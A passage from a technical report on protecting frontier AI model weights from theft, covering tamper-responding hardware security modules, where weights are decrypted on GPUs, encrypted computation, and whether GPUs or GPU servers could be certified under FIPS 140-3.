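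The policy also shows where the secrets are:

| Memory | Keeps data without power? | Examples of what it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Ferroelectric RAM | Yes | A 256-bit root secret called KRESET, in plaintext |
| Flash | Yes | The private keys with which most of the card's services identify themselves, encrypted under a key derived from KRESET; a 256-bit module key called KM, in plaintext |
| RAM | No | Customers' own keys while the card is using them, in plaintext; temporary keys for connections |

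When the card shuts down, the keys in RAM disappear. KRESET and KM remain as plaintext in non-volatile memory, so only the epoxy protects them from someone who takes the card to a workshop. The epoxy is a real barrier that a laboratory has tested. But going by its security policy, the card does not destroy all its keys under attack, so buyers can't assume that every Level 3 HSM does.

KRESET is a 32-byte secret that controls access to several other keys. The card uses it to derive the key that encrypts them in flash memory, so once the card overwrites KRESET, they are useless even if someone copies the flash chip. Similarly, the card can export customers' keys as encrypted files and load them again when needed, so a customer with very many keys doesn't need a card with a very large memory.

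### A Level 4 module: IBM's cryptographic coprocessors

IBM designed its cryptographic coprocessors, which are cards that plug into a server, to destroy their secrets when someone attacks them. According to Tech Monitor, the IBM 4758 was the first product to reach Level 4 of FIPS 140-1, the original version of the standard. IBM told the publication that the card would erase its sensitive information whenever it sensed penetration, radiation, abnormal voltage, or excessive heat or cold.

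IBM produced the 4758 in two versions that differed in almost exactly the way the physical requirements at Levels 3 and 4 differ. The Level 4 version had a conductive mesh around its electronics, while the Level 3 version relied mainly on a contact that detected the removal of its cover. Cryptsoft's *Certificate 117* lists the Level 3 version at Level 3 for physical security and Level 4 in most other areas, including key management and self-tests, so the card was Level 3 overall.

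A mesh of this kind works like a burglar alarm wire wrapped around a parcel:

1. A small current runs through fine conductive lines that cover the electronics on all sides.
2. A drill or blade breaks a line, or presses two lines together, which changes the current.
3. A monitoring circuit detects the change and triggers the erasure.
4. The memory holding the root secrets loses its contents before the attacker can reach it.

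The lines must be too close together for an attacker to make a useful hole between them. The monitoring circuit also needs its own battery, since an attacker could otherwise disable it by unplugging the card.

Designers of such devices usually keep the root secrets in static RAM, which loses its data without power, and use the same battery to preserve them. The device can then respond simply by cutting off the battery supply and discharging the memory. Extreme cold slows the loss of data, and radiation can make memory cells retain traces of what they held, so an attacker might use either to preserve the secrets before cutting through the mesh. The other sensors let the device detect the cold or radiation and erase its memory while erasure still works.

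A later card, the IBM 4770-001, also reached Level 4. NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023) describes it as a multi-chip embedded module with a "secured tamper responding hardware boundary". IBM (2023) reports in its security policy that the card meets Level 4 in every applicable area. NIST marks only the mitigation of other attacks as not applicable.

This is good evidence that a company can make a whole expansion card respond to tampering from any direction. It is weaker evidence about the current standard, because the certificate is for FIPS 140-2 and reached its sunset date in September 2026. atsec lists mandatory EFP and protection against fault induction among the changes FIPS 140-3 made at Level 4, and the old certificate doesn't show that the card would meet those requirements.

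### Why response suits small secrets

People destroyed secrets to prevent their capture long before electronics. Navies weighted their codebooks so they would sink when a crew threw them overboard. Crews and soldiers were often too slow in a surprise attack, so the makers of some mechanical cipher machines designed them to wipe the key settings when someone opened the case. Both methods relied on the secret being small and in one place.

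The same is true of an HSM. The nShield's security policy lists the size of each secret the card uses for its own operation. One copy of each, excluding customers' keys, totals about 2.4 kilobytes. A two-terabyte set of model weights is roughly 800 million times as large.

Erasing more data takes longer. At ten gigabytes per second, overwriting 2.4 kilobytes takes about a quarter of a microsecond, while overwriting two terabytes takes 200 seconds. An attacker with a drill can do a lot in that time, and might also cut the power before the erasure finishes. A small battery can then power the erasure of a few kilobytes, but overwriting terabytes would take far more energy.

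Encryption avoids this problem for stored data. Schaffer notes that modules don't have to zeroise CSPs that are already encrypted, so a designer can keep a short key in memory built for fast erasure and encrypt everything else with it. Erasing the key makes the rest unreadable, whether it's a few dozen other keys or two terabytes of weights. An HSM that destroys its keys under attack could protect encrypted weights on a disk very well, provided no other copy of the key exists.

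Erasing the key would not protect plaintext weights that a processor had already loaded, so the response would have to destroy the weights themselves. This may be possible, because accelerators have much faster memory than the example above assumes, many chips can overwrite their memory at the same time, and that memory loses its contents without power. But the designer would have to detect an attack on any of the chips and clear every copy before an attacker could chill the memory or read it out. The difficulty would depend on how many places hold plaintext weights while a model is training or running.

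## Where weights are decrypted during training and inference

A running model has plaintext weights in several kinds of memory and on many chips at once for as long as the service runs, whereas a good hardware module keeps a plaintext key in one place and uses it there.

### From the disk to the arithmetic units

On an ordinary GPU server, weights pass through five places on their way from storage to calculation.

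| Place | Form of the weights | Who could read them |
|---|---|---|
| Disk or network storage | Ciphertext | Someone with the file and permission to use its key |
| The server's main memory | Plaintext, once a program on the CPU has decrypted the file | Administrators, malware with administrator rights, and the cloud operator |
| The PCIe link, which connects the CPU to the accelerator | Plaintext | Someone who attaches a recording device to the link |
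| The accelerator's memory | Plaintext | Software that controls the accelerator, debugging tools, and someone who can probe the memory |
| Caches and arithmetic units inside the accelerator | Plaintext | Code running on the chip, and an attacker with laboratory equipment |

A bus analyser can record the traffic on a PCIe link. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe these analysers as common in the industry, where engineers use them to debug new chips. They also warn about the baseboard management controller, a small second computer that technicians use to maintain a server remotely. Someone who logs in to it can get full access to the rest of the machine.

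Confidential computing, which means running a workload in hardware-isolated memory that the machine's operator cannot normally read, removes some of these openings. On NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, it can work like this:

1. The CPU decrypts the weights inside an isolated virtual machine.
2. NVIDIA's driver encrypts them again, with a key it shares with the GPU, and puts the ciphertext in ordinary memory called a bounce buffer.
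3. The GPU copies the ciphertext across the PCIe link, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into its own protected memory.

The operator and anyone using a bus analyser now see only ciphertext, and the GPU blocks the management controller from accessing customers' data. But the weights are still plaintext in the GPU's memory and arithmetic units, and NVIDIA treats sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope.

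*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, describes a stricter design in which only the accelerator can obtain the decryption key, so the CPU forwards ciphertext it can't read. The accelerator still has to decrypt the weights, because it needs their actual values to multiply them.

This is why a draft standard for protecting weights from the most capable states asks for tamper protection well beyond the part of a chip that holds keys. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, want it wherever confidential data exists in plaintext, including the accelerator's memory and compute cores. (SL5 is the highest of RAND's five security levels for weights, which are unrelated to the Levels of FIPS 140-3.)

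### Why the weights stay in memory

A language model generates text one token at a time. The server adds each token to the text so far and runs the model again, so a 500-token answer takes about 500 runs. Some models use only part of their weights for each token, but the next token may use a different part, so the server keeps all the weights loaded.

A model with one trillion weights at one byte each takes up 1 TB, or 1,000 GB. This is a realistic size, since Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models of 2025 between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters. An NVIDIA H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the model needs at least 13 GPUs (1,000 / 80 = 12.5). Those 13 have only 40 GB left for everything else, including the intermediate results that the server keeps for each conversation. In practice, the developer would probably use two servers with eight GPUs each.

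NVIDIA's newer B200 has more memory, about 180 GB, so six could hold the same model. But a popular service runs many copies, and 100 copies would put plaintext weights on at least 600 B200s or 1,300 H100s.

Splitting the model across GPUs makes theft from memory harder, since each H100 holds only about a thirteenth of the weights and a thief who takes one doesn't get a working model. However, an intruder who controls the software that loads the weights could get all of them.

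### How fast an engine would have to decrypt

One way to reduce the exposure would be to keep the weights encrypted and decrypt each piece just before using it, but doing this fast enough is difficult. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists the H100's memory bandwidth as 3.35 TB per second. In the 13-GPU example, each chip holds about 77 GB of weights and can read them all in 23 milliseconds, which allows at most about 43 tokens per second for a single conversation.

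If the developer instead kept the encrypted weights in the server's main memory and sent them to the GPUs for every token, they would have to cross a PCIe 5.0 link, which carries 63 GB per second. Each GPU would wait about 1.2 seconds for its share, over 50 times as long. Decrypting at the PCIe link is therefore practical when the server loads a model once, but much too slow to do for every token.

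An AES engine between an H100's memory and its processor would have to handle the full memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB per second. A circuit that processed one 16-byte AES block per clock cycle at 2 GHz would handle 32 GB per second, so an H100 would need about 105 of them. A B200, with roughly 8 TB per second of memory bandwidth, would need about 250. A chip designer could probably build this, though the circuits would take up space and use power. CPUs with confidential computing already encrypt their main memory, but that memory is much slower than a GPU's.

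Memory encryption of this kind would stop an attacker from reading the weights by probing the memory or chilling it to preserve its contents. The weights would still become plaintext as they entered the processor, and the arithmetic units would work on them unencrypted.

### What training adds

During inference the weights don't change, so a developer can encrypt the file once and load it many times. Training changes them at every step. In the simplest method, the computer calculates a gradient, which shows how to adjust each weight to reduce the model's error, and applies

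w(t+1) = w(t) − η · g(t)

where w(t) is the weights at step t, g(t) is the gradient and η is a small number called the learning rate. Someone with an old copy of the weights, the learning rate and every later gradient could use this formula to calculate the current weights. Gradients therefore need protection too, though a few of them on their own reveal much less.

Most developers use more elaborate methods that also keep an optimiser state, a set of running averages of past gradients. A common recipe needs about 16 bytes for each weight:

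| Data | Bytes per weight |
|---|---|
| Weights used in the calculation | 2 |
| Gradients | 2 |
| A more precise copy of the weights | 4 |
| Two running averages | 8 |

The trillion-weight model would then need 16 TB during training, enough to fill the memory of 200 H100s. Two of the four rows are copies of the weights. Large training runs also keep several replicas of the model, each processing different data, which multiplies the number of copies.

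Training also writes checkpoints, snapshots that let the developer resume after a crash. A checkpoint with the precise weights and both running averages would be about 12 TB here. If the developer saved one every hour and kept each for a day, it would have 24 versions of the model in 288 TB of files. A version from late in training may be almost as useful to a thief as the finished model. Checkpoints are data at rest, so a certified module can protect them like any other file. But the developer has to decrypt a checkpoint to resume training or test the model, and every program that does so needs access to a key.

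Training also moves data between chips. The replicas combine their gradients at every step, and some methods split each replica's weights across many chips and send them over the links whenever a chip needs them. Hopper's confidential mode for eight GPUs sends this traffic unencrypted over NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs. Blackwell encrypts it for up to eight GPUs in one virtual machine. A frontier training run uses thousands of GPUs, so much of its traffic also crosses a network between servers.

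Thiergart and colleagues would require encryption on every link between accelerators that handle the protected models. Links between buildings would pass through two network encryptors in series, from different suppliers, each validated to FIPS 140-3 Level 3 or higher. They rely on FIPS validation for these encryptors, the kind of device the standard was written for, and set separate requirements for the accelerators. They would also keep each group of machines with direct access to the weights in one building and cap the data that can leave it. They concede that this may make training across several sites infeasible.

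### Research that reads the weights

Some staff need direct access to a model's weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights to adapt a model to a new task. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, requires researchers to examine the weights and the values the model calculates with them. Thiergart and colleagues list both, along with training and inference, as work that needs this access.

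They propose doing this work inside the isolated group of machines, with only approved and signed code. Ordinary practice has been looser. In a 2025 talk titled *Security*, Thiergart said that researchers at AI developers sometimes still had weights on their own hardware and laptops, though she expected that to become less common. An attacker who steals a plaintext copy from a laptop doesn't have to defeat the protections on the data centre's GPUs.

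### Computing without decrypting

So far, the argument has assumed that a processor needs plaintext weights. Two families of cryptographic methods challenge that assumption.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on ciphertext. Given encrypted versions of 3 and 4, it can produce an encrypted 7 without exposing any of the three numbers. Most homomorphic encryption work on language models uses the CKKS scheme, which packs thousands of numbers into one ciphertext and can add them, multiply them and shift their positions. CKKS can't directly calculate the other functions that a language model needs, so programmers approximate them with polynomials.

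Each ciphertext also allows only a limited number of successive multiplications before the computer has to refresh it, a slow step called bootstrapping. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, measured 368 milliseconds for one bootstrap on an H100. Generating one token with GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, took 1,072 bootstraps.

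Secure multiparty computation instead splits each secret into shares held by several computers. To split the number 20, for example, one server could get 73 and another 47. The shares add up to 120, and keeping only the last two digits gives 20. Neither share alone reveals anything about the secret. The servers can add secrets by adding their own shares, but multiplication and most other functions require the servers to exchange messages and use extra random data prepared in advance. Operators who collude, or an intruder who breaks into both servers, can recover the secret.

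Either method could in principle protect weights, but most researchers have used them to protect prompts. Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025) assume in *Cerium* that the server holds the weights in plaintext, as do Kanpak and Unat. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built Themis, an open-source system for running a language model on encrypted prompts, and state that they don't protect the server's weights.

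Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, reviewed 62 systems and counted 49 that protect both the user's input and the model. The term "model privacy" can mislead here, because they define it as hiding the weights from the user, while a developer worried about theft from its data centre needs to hide them from the server.

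Weights can also stay encrypted during inference. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) describes encrypted weights as one of the two common set-ups for homomorphic encryption. If both the weights and the prompts are encrypted, the server has to multiply ciphertext by ciphertext, which takes substantially more computation than multiplying ciphertext by plaintext, according to *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026). In the simplest design, one key decrypts both the weights and the answers, so someone has to keep it away from the server and decrypt every answer for the user.

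Secret sharing avoids that bottleneck because no single key decrypts everything. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) treats the weights as public by default, but its method also works with weights split between two servers. A developer that ran both servers would still have to prevent any single intruder or dishonest administrator from accessing both.

### How slow it is

The table gives some of the best recent results, plus PUMA, a multiparty system from 2023 that was the first to run a model with 7 billion weights. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of hosted-model security, is the source for PUMA's time. Llama-3-8B is a small Meta model with 8 billion weights. The prompt times are for processing a 128-token prompt, before the model can produce its first token.

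| Source | Method | Model | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | Homomorphic | Llama-3-8B | Eight RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 seconds per prompt |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Homomorphic | Llama-3-8B | Eight B200s | 43 seconds per prompt |
| Fan and colleagues | Homomorphic | Llama-3-8B | One H100 | 366 seconds per prompt |
| Kanpak and Unat | Homomorphic | GPT-2 small | One H100 | 544 seconds per token |
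| *From Models to Services*, on PUMA | Multiparty | 7 billion weights | Three parties | About 5 minutes per token |

Jayashankar and colleagues took 241 seconds to run the same prompt with encryption on a single B200, about 12,000 times as long as the 0.02 seconds they needed without it. The original weights take up 16 GB of memory at two bytes per weight. Converting them into the form that CKKS requires increased this to 112 TB, which the team compressed to 982 GB.

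Generating an answer under encryption is harder than reading a prompt. Kanpak and Unat ran the whole process on the server, including choosing each token under encryption, so that the user could go offline. They project that Llama-3-8B would need 0.44 hours of bootstrapping per token, which comes to more than nine days for a 500-token answer.

The fastest reported times for multiparty computation exclude part of the work. Das and colleagues report that SIGMA, a 2024 system, takes 23 to 38 seconds per token on models with 7 to 13 billion weights. Those times exclude preparing and delivering 255 to 419 GB of single-use key material for each query. Ma and colleagues made the method 1.24 to 1.5 times faster on smaller models.

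These systems are improving quickly. *CryptoTensors* (2025), which proposes a secure file format for models, put the time for fully encrypted inference at several minutes for a model with about 100 million weights. A system by You and colleagues now takes 4.9 seconds on eight H100s to run BERT-Base, which is about that size. But the largest model run with conventional methods of this kind has stayed at 13 billion weights since 2024, according to Das and colleagues. For a model with 405 billion weights, they project between 6 minutes and 23 hours per token, depending on the method. If speed doubled every year, closing a 12,000-fold gap would take more than 13 years. Most of these times are also for systems that leave the weights in plaintext on the server.

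Hardware isolation adds very little overhead by comparison. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik et al., 2025) reports a 4 to 8 per cent loss of throughput on H100s in confidential mode, and *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites earlier benchmarks with overhead below 7 per cent. The overhead is low because the GPU still computes on plaintext. Vendors may describe both approaches as protecting data "in use", so a buyer should ask whether the processor ever decrypts the weights.

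NIST's list of approved security functions for FIPS 140-3, in SP 800-140C, includes AES, hashing and digital signatures, but not homomorphic encryption schemes such as CKKS or the multiparty protocols that run a model on secret shares. A module could offer either technique only as a non-approved service, and a federal agency would have to treat weights protected only by these techniques as plaintext. The developer could add AES encryption for storage and transport, but the server would have to remove it before running the model.

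## Whether a GPU or a GPU server could be certified

A GPU can be certified as a cryptographic module under FIPS 140-3. NIST validated NVIDIA's H100 Tensor Core GPU, a widely used AI accelerator, on 28 July 2026 under certificate 5446. Corsec, the consultancy that worked with NVIDIA on the process, gives the overall result as Level 2 in its announcement, *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*. How much the certificate helps with model weights depends on where NVIDIA drew the module's boundary.

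### What the H100 certificate establishes

The H100 could reasonably be considered a cryptographic module because, in confidential computing mode, it decrypts data from the CPU.

Because the H100 is certified at Level 2 overall, it must have reached at least Level 2 in every area that applies to it, including physical security. It should therefore have an opaque covering that shows signs of tampering, but Level 2 doesn't require it to erase its secrets when someone opens it.

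The boundary is less clear. NIST's list records only the module's name, its type (hardware) and the date. Corsec mentions the H100's confidential computing as a product feature, without tying it to the certificate. Neither source settles whether the GPU's memory is inside the boundary, which services the laboratory tested or which secrets the module holds. There are three plausible places for the boundary:

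| Boundary | GPU memory | Consequence for weights |
|---|---|---|
| The whole circuit board | Inside | The board's physical protection would also surround the weights |
| The chip package | Inside, because NVIDIA mounts the H100's memory in the same package as its processor | The package would surround the weights, but not the connections on the board |
| A security processor within the chip | Outside | The certificate would cover keys and cryptography but not the place where the weights sit |

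A module's name has to describe what is inside the boundary, so "H100 Tensor Core GPU" suggests that the boundary is the board or the package. Even if so, NVIDIA might have excluded the arithmetic units from the standard's requirements. A customer's weights would not be CSPs under any of the three boundaries.

The security policy for certificate 5446 should resolve this. A developer would want to check its boundary diagram, its lists of excluded components and secrets, and whether the approved mode requires confidential computing to be on. If the approved mode doesn't require it, a developer could run the GPU as certified while sending it weights in plaintext.

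### Certifying one block of a chip

A vendor can seek certification for only part of a chip. Item 2.3.B of NIST's Implementation Guidance covers sub-chip cryptographic subsystems, where the module is a single cryptographic block within a larger chip, somewhat as an HSM card can be a module within a server.

Such a block could decrypt weights as follows:

1. Another part of the chip sends encrypted weights to the block.
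2. The block decrypts them with a key that it holds.
3. The block passes the plaintext back over a connection inside the chip.

At the last step, the weights leave the module but stay on the chip. The certificate covers how the module handles its key, but not the processor cores that receive the plaintext weights.

Storage companies often use this approach, and their module names show that the boundary covers only part of the chip. For example, NIST lists a "Controller Sub Chip Security Subsystem" from Micron and a "Cryptographic Sub-Chip" from Samsung. In February 2026, NIST began allowing several sub-chip subsystems on one certificate if they meet conditions in its management manual. A chip with separate blocks for storage encryption and secure start-up might need only one certificate, which would save the vendor some paperwork. The area between the blocks would still be outside the boundary.

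NVIDIA seems to have taken this route with Vera, the CPU it pairs with its Rubin GPUs. The validated module is the "NVIDIA Vera PSC Cryptographic Module". PSC probably stands for platform security controller, NVIDIA's name for a security processor in some of its other chips. If so, the module is that small processor and not the CPU around it.

Google has certificates for five kinds of module that also look like parts of a larger chip. NIST's list, as of early December 2026, has two certificates for each:

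| Google module | Type | Certificates | Validated in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Volatile Memory express (NVMe) Data Path Security Cluster | Hardware | 5359, 5455 | 29 June, 30 July |
| B227 True Random Number Generator | Hardware | 5434, 5539 | 22 July, 5 October |
| Integrated Compute Complex | Firmware | 5550, 5558 | 10 October, 20 October |
| Inline Crypto Engine | Hardware | 5565, 5594 | 30 October, 19 November |
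| Look-aside Cryptography and Compression Engine | Hardware | 5593, 5605 | 19 November, 26 November |

An inline engine encrypts data as it passes through, while a look-aside engine receives work from another part of the chip and returns the result.

These blocks probably don't come from Google's AI accelerators. NIST's list of modules under test on 28 November 2026 includes a Look-aside Cryptography and Compression Engine from Intel, along with an Intel module that contains the B227 random number generator. Intel and Google jointly designed a chip that handles networking and storage for servers, and the shared names fit that chip much better than an accelerator. All five Google names were also still on the list, with a start date of 25 February 2026, presumably for further versions.

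The same list had no NVIDIA entry. That doesn't rule out a certificate for a newer GPU soon, since a module leaves the list once its laboratory submits the test report.

### Three larger boundaries

A vendor that wanted a Level 3 or Level 4 certificate with plaintext weights inside the boundary could draw that boundary around one GPU, a server or a rack. The H100 figures below come from OpenZeka's *NVIDIA H100 Tensor Core GPU*, a reseller's page, and the other figures are approximate.

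| Boundary | Example | GPU memory | Heat | What still crosses the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | One H100 | 80 GB | Up to 0.7 kW | Data from the CPU and traffic with all other GPUs |
| Server | Eight H100s | 640 GB | About 10 kW | Traffic with storage and other servers |
| Rack | NVIDIA GB200 NVL72, with 72 Blackwell GPUs | About 13 TB | About 120 kW | Traffic with storage and other racks |

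Of these, only the rack could hold all of a model with a trillion one-byte weights.

Size alone doesn't prevent certification. NIST lists Juniper's MX2020, a router that fills an equipment rack, as a hardware module. Vendors don't usually seek Level 4 for routers, though, and an accelerator becomes harder to certify as the Level rises.

### Getting the heat out

A conventional HSM card can sit in a block of epoxy because it produces little heat. An H100 can't, at least not without help. Heat flow through a slab follows

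ΔT = P · d / (k · A)

where ΔT is the temperature difference across the slab, P is the power, d is the thickness, k is the material's thermal conductivity and A is the area. Take 5 mm of a fairly conductive epoxy, at 1 watt per metre per degree, covering a square 10 cm on each side. To pass 700 watts through it, one face would have to be 350°C hotter than the other.

The designer therefore needs either metal that passes through the epoxy, as on the nShield 5s, or openings for air. Air cooling needs large openings. Supermicro (2026) sells a GPU server with ten 8 cm fans and four 3,200-watt power supplies, one of them a spare. If the server used the full 9,600 watts from the other three and the air warmed by 10°C as it passed through, the fans would have to move about 0.8 cubic metres of air per second. It is hard to let that much air through an enclosure that must also keep out a bent wire.

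Liquid cooling is a good solution to this problem. About 14 litres of water a minute, warming by the same 10°C, would carry the heat away, and that flow fits through a pipe 2 cm wide. The liquid runs through a cold plate, a hollow metal block pressed against the chip. The plate can form part of a strong, opaque enclosure with no vents, so I expect heat to be manageable at Level 3.

Level 4 is harder, because the envelope has to detect a drill from any direction, including through the cold plate. The designer could put a sensing film between the plate and the chip, but a plastic film 0.2 mm thick, with a thermal conductivity of 0.2 W/m·K and the same 10 cm square area, would add 70°C. With coolant at 40°C, the chip would run above 110°C, which is hotter than GPUs normally run. The designer could instead wrap the film around the outside of the plate and let the pipes pass through it. An attacker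 might then work through a pipe, so the pipes would need bends or sensors.

A rack needs a much larger envelope. A cabinet 2 metres high, 0.6 metres wide and 1.2 metres deep has a surface of nearly 9 square metres, compared with about 0.05 for an HSM card. Every extra join and cable opening is another place for a gap or a false alarm. Heat is an engineering problem, and cost is a further barrier to a Level 4 rack, but the standard doesn't forbid any of these designs.

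### Links that carry plaintext

A boundary around one GPU leaves its connections to other GPUs outside. NVLink on the H100 can carry about 900 GB per second in total. Encrypting all of it would take about 28 AES circuits at 32 GB per second each, the rate used earlier for memory encryption. This is easily achievable, and Blackwell already encrypts NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs.

However, the standard doesn't require this encryption for weights, because they are user data. A GPU could be certified at Level 3 while sending slices of a model to neighbouring GPUs in plaintext, provided its keys stayed protected.

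A vendor can instead widen the boundary to include the links. A boundary around a server encloses the connections among eight GPUs, and a boundary around a rack encloses those among 72. Traffic to the next server or rack still crosses the boundary, but over fewer and slower connections, which are easier to encrypt.

### Code that changes every week

A GPU runs whatever code its customer gives it, whereas an HSM runs a fixed set of programs from its vendor. AI developers constantly rewrite their code to make training and inference faster. Of the obstacles to certification, this one is due most to the standard itself.

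ISO/IEC 19790 defines three kinds of operating environment. In a non-modifiable environment, nobody can change the software. In a limited environment, the module accepts changes only under its own controls, such as a check of the vendor's signature. In a modifiable environment, an operator can add or alter programs, as on an ordinary server. The standard sets specific requirements for modifiable environments only up to Level 2, so a vendor aiming for Level 3 normally has to show that its module's environment is non-modifiable or limited. That would be hard to show for a GPU if customers' programs counted as part of the module.

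A vendor could avoid the problem by putting the keys and cryptography in a separate security processor with its own fixed firmware. It would then argue that the compute cores should be excluded from the requirements because they do no cryptography and can't interfere with the processor that does. This could well get the GPU certified at a higher Level, but the requirements wouldn't apply to the compute cores, which are the part of the chip that works on the weights.

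Another option is to let the GPU run only signed code, which would move it closer to a limited environment. Thiergart and colleagues want this anyway for accelerators that hold the most sensitive models. But a developer's signature doesn't show that a laboratory has tested the code, and a developer that signed new code every week would change it too often for a certificate to cover each version. The code would have to count as something the module carries, not as part of the validated module.

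### Updates and repairs

The validated module's own firmware also changes, so an operator may have to choose between a certified version with a known security flaw and a corrected version that is still waiting for validation. In April 2026, NIST clarified that a vendor can replace all of a module's software through its normal loading process without claiming a "complete image replacement". That simplifies some updates, but the new version still needs validation.

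The dates for NVIDIA's and Google's modules give some idea of the wait:

- The H100 went on sale in 2022. It was on a list of modules under test that sec-certs preserved in autumn 2025, and the certificate followed about nine months later. NVIDIA had already brought out Blackwell by then.
- Vera's security module was faster. According to sec-certs' *NVIDIA Vera PSC Cryptographic Module*, it reached the CMVP on 21 August 2026. The certificate came 94 days later, though that excludes the laboratory's work.
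- Google's NVMe module was under test from 30 November 2023, as sec-certs' *Non-Volatile Memory express (NVMe) Data Path Security Cluster (DPSC) Module* records. The first certificate under that name came 31 months later, possibly for a different version.

The comparison between the H100 and Vera slightly favours certifying a small block, which a vendor might also reuse in its next chip, but these are only two cases. The H100 may have been slow because it was NVIDIA's first GPU to go through certification. Either way, the barrier is partly the standard's rules and partly the cost of repeated testing.

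Repair is mostly a matter of cost. When an HSM card fails, its owner can destroy it and buy another. An eight-GPU server costs far more, and it has more parts that can fail. Suppose that each GPU has a 5 per cent chance of failing in a year, an assumed figure. The chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

for n GPUs. That comes to 34 per cent for a server with eight and more than 97 per cent for a rack with 72.

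At Level 3, a technician could open a door to replace a failed GPU. Opening it would erase the keys, so the technician would then load new ones. At Level 4, the repair might require cutting through the mesh and sending the enclosure back to the factory. The vendor could build in spare GPUs and switch off the ones that fail, or seal each GPU separately so that a fault ruins only that one. Sealing them separately would again expose the traffic on the links between them. A larger boundary would hide more of that traffic but make each repair more expensive.

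### Erasing 80 gigabytes

Memory size turns out to be less of a problem than it first appears. An H100 can write to its memory at up to 3.35 TB per second, so clearing all 80 GB takes

80 / 3,350 = 0.024 seconds

and every GPU in a server or rack can do it at the same time. At full power, each H100 would use about 17 joules, so a bank of capacitors could supply the energy if an attacker cut the mains.

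This assumes that the chip still works when the alarm goes off. If the attacker has already damaged it, the designer can rely on GPU memory losing its contents soon after power is cut. Chilling the memory slows the loss, but H100 memory starts out hot and shares a package with the processor, so an attacker can't simply unplug it and freeze it, as they might with an ordinary server's memory.

An enclosure around a whole server would also have to erase the CPU's memory, or encrypt it and erase the key. Overwriting two terabytes of memory at 500 GB per second would take four seconds.

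The standard isn't a barrier to certifying a GPU or a GPU server. The laboratory's findings on zeroisation would be the same whether a vendor cleared the weights in 24 milliseconds or left them untouched.

### Protection wherever there is plaintext

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires tamper protection wherever data is in plaintext, not just around keys. It lists this requirement under SR-9, the SP 800-53 control for tamper resistance and detection. A module that protects only its key store could satisfy FIPS 140-3 and fail the draft's requirement.

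Thiergart and colleagues think current accelerators fall short, partly because vendors leave physical attacks out of their threat models. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Hardware features take years to develop, so they urge developers to approach chip vendors while a design is still at the architecture stage.

Their draft also calls for shielded racks around systems that process the protected models. The shielding is meant to contain radio emissions that could leak information, so it isn't a tamper-responding enclosure. But an SL5 data centre would already have a metal cabinet around each rack, and a designer could perhaps add sensors to it. The draft also requires two vetted people to be present in the most sensitive areas, so an attacker would have much less time alone with the hardware than someone who had taken an HSM to a workshop.

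Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes that the US government pay for some of the missing technology. The proposal has three parts that bear on enclosures:

- funding to bring anti-tamper technology into standard hardware design
- testbeds where specialists would try to break into AI hardware
- research on protecting whole clusters against advanced physical attacks

Nevo wants the research to reach at least level 5 of 9 on the technology readiness scale, roughly when a prototype works in realistic conditions. That target suggests protection for whole clusters was at an earlier stage. Nevo also acknowledges that the government has been unwilling to share some anti-tamper technology because it is sensitive, so public certificates may understate what is technically possible.

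### A server inside a tamper-responding enclosure

The closest precedent for a certified AI server is the ENFORCER, made by Private Machines, a small New York company. NIST's *Certificate #3932* (2021) describes the ENFORCER R1 as a Level 4 enclosure that immediately erases the module's critical security parameters when someone tampers with it. The certificate was for FIPS 140-2 and reached its sunset date in May 2026, according to sec-certs' *ENFORCER R1*. HashiCorp's partner page, *Private Machines*, promotes the product line as a server that can run Vault, HashiCorp's program for storing passwords and keys.

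NIST validated a successor, the ENFORCER R2, under the current standard on 9 November 2026 (certificate 5569). According to *Private Machines Inc*, a page in the CyberSecTools product directory, the company designed the R2 for Level 4, and it runs standard operating systems and applications inside its tamper boundary. NIST's list omits levels, so a buyer would need to check the certificate to confirm that the R2 achieved Level 4.

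The ENFORCER is strong evidence that a general-purpose computer can work inside an enclosure that responds to tampering, but weaker evidence that a GPU can. The R1's version numbers match the names of Supermicro boards for small servers, whose processors use far less power than an H100. CyberSecTools describes the R2 as using ordinary x86 processors.

The R1's certificate also shows how a vendor can deal with changing code. It lists three pieces of validated firmware, none of which is a general-purpose operating system. It also refers to "other excluded components", which suggests that the server board may be one of them. On that reading, the laboratory tested the enclosure and the security firmware but not the computer inside, so a customer could change the computer's applications without affecting the certificate.

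### What a laboratory would and wouldn't test

An AI version of this product might put eight liquid-cooled GPUs inside a Level 4 envelope. Its certificate would be worth having because a laboratory would have tried to get through the envelope without setting off the alarm, and would have tested the encryption, key handling and response to abnormal temperature and voltage.

Other things that matter to a developer would fall outside the tests:

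- **Erasure of the weights.** The laboratory would check that the CSPs disappear, and the weights could remain in GPU memory.
- **Theft over the network.** An intruder who took control of the inference software could send the weights out through a normal data interface without touching the envelope.
- **Side channels from the model.** The tests for non-invasive attacks look for leaks of the module's secrets. They would not show whether power use or timing revealed weights during a calculation.

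A vendor could close part of the first gap by designing the GPUs to encrypt everything in their memory. The memory key would then be a CSP, because its disclosure would compromise the module's encryption. The Level 4 envelope would have to erase that key when someone broke in, which would make the 80 GB of weights in each GPU's memory unreadable. The only plaintext left would be in the caches and arithmetic units, which on an H100 hold tens of megabytes and lose their contents quickly without power.

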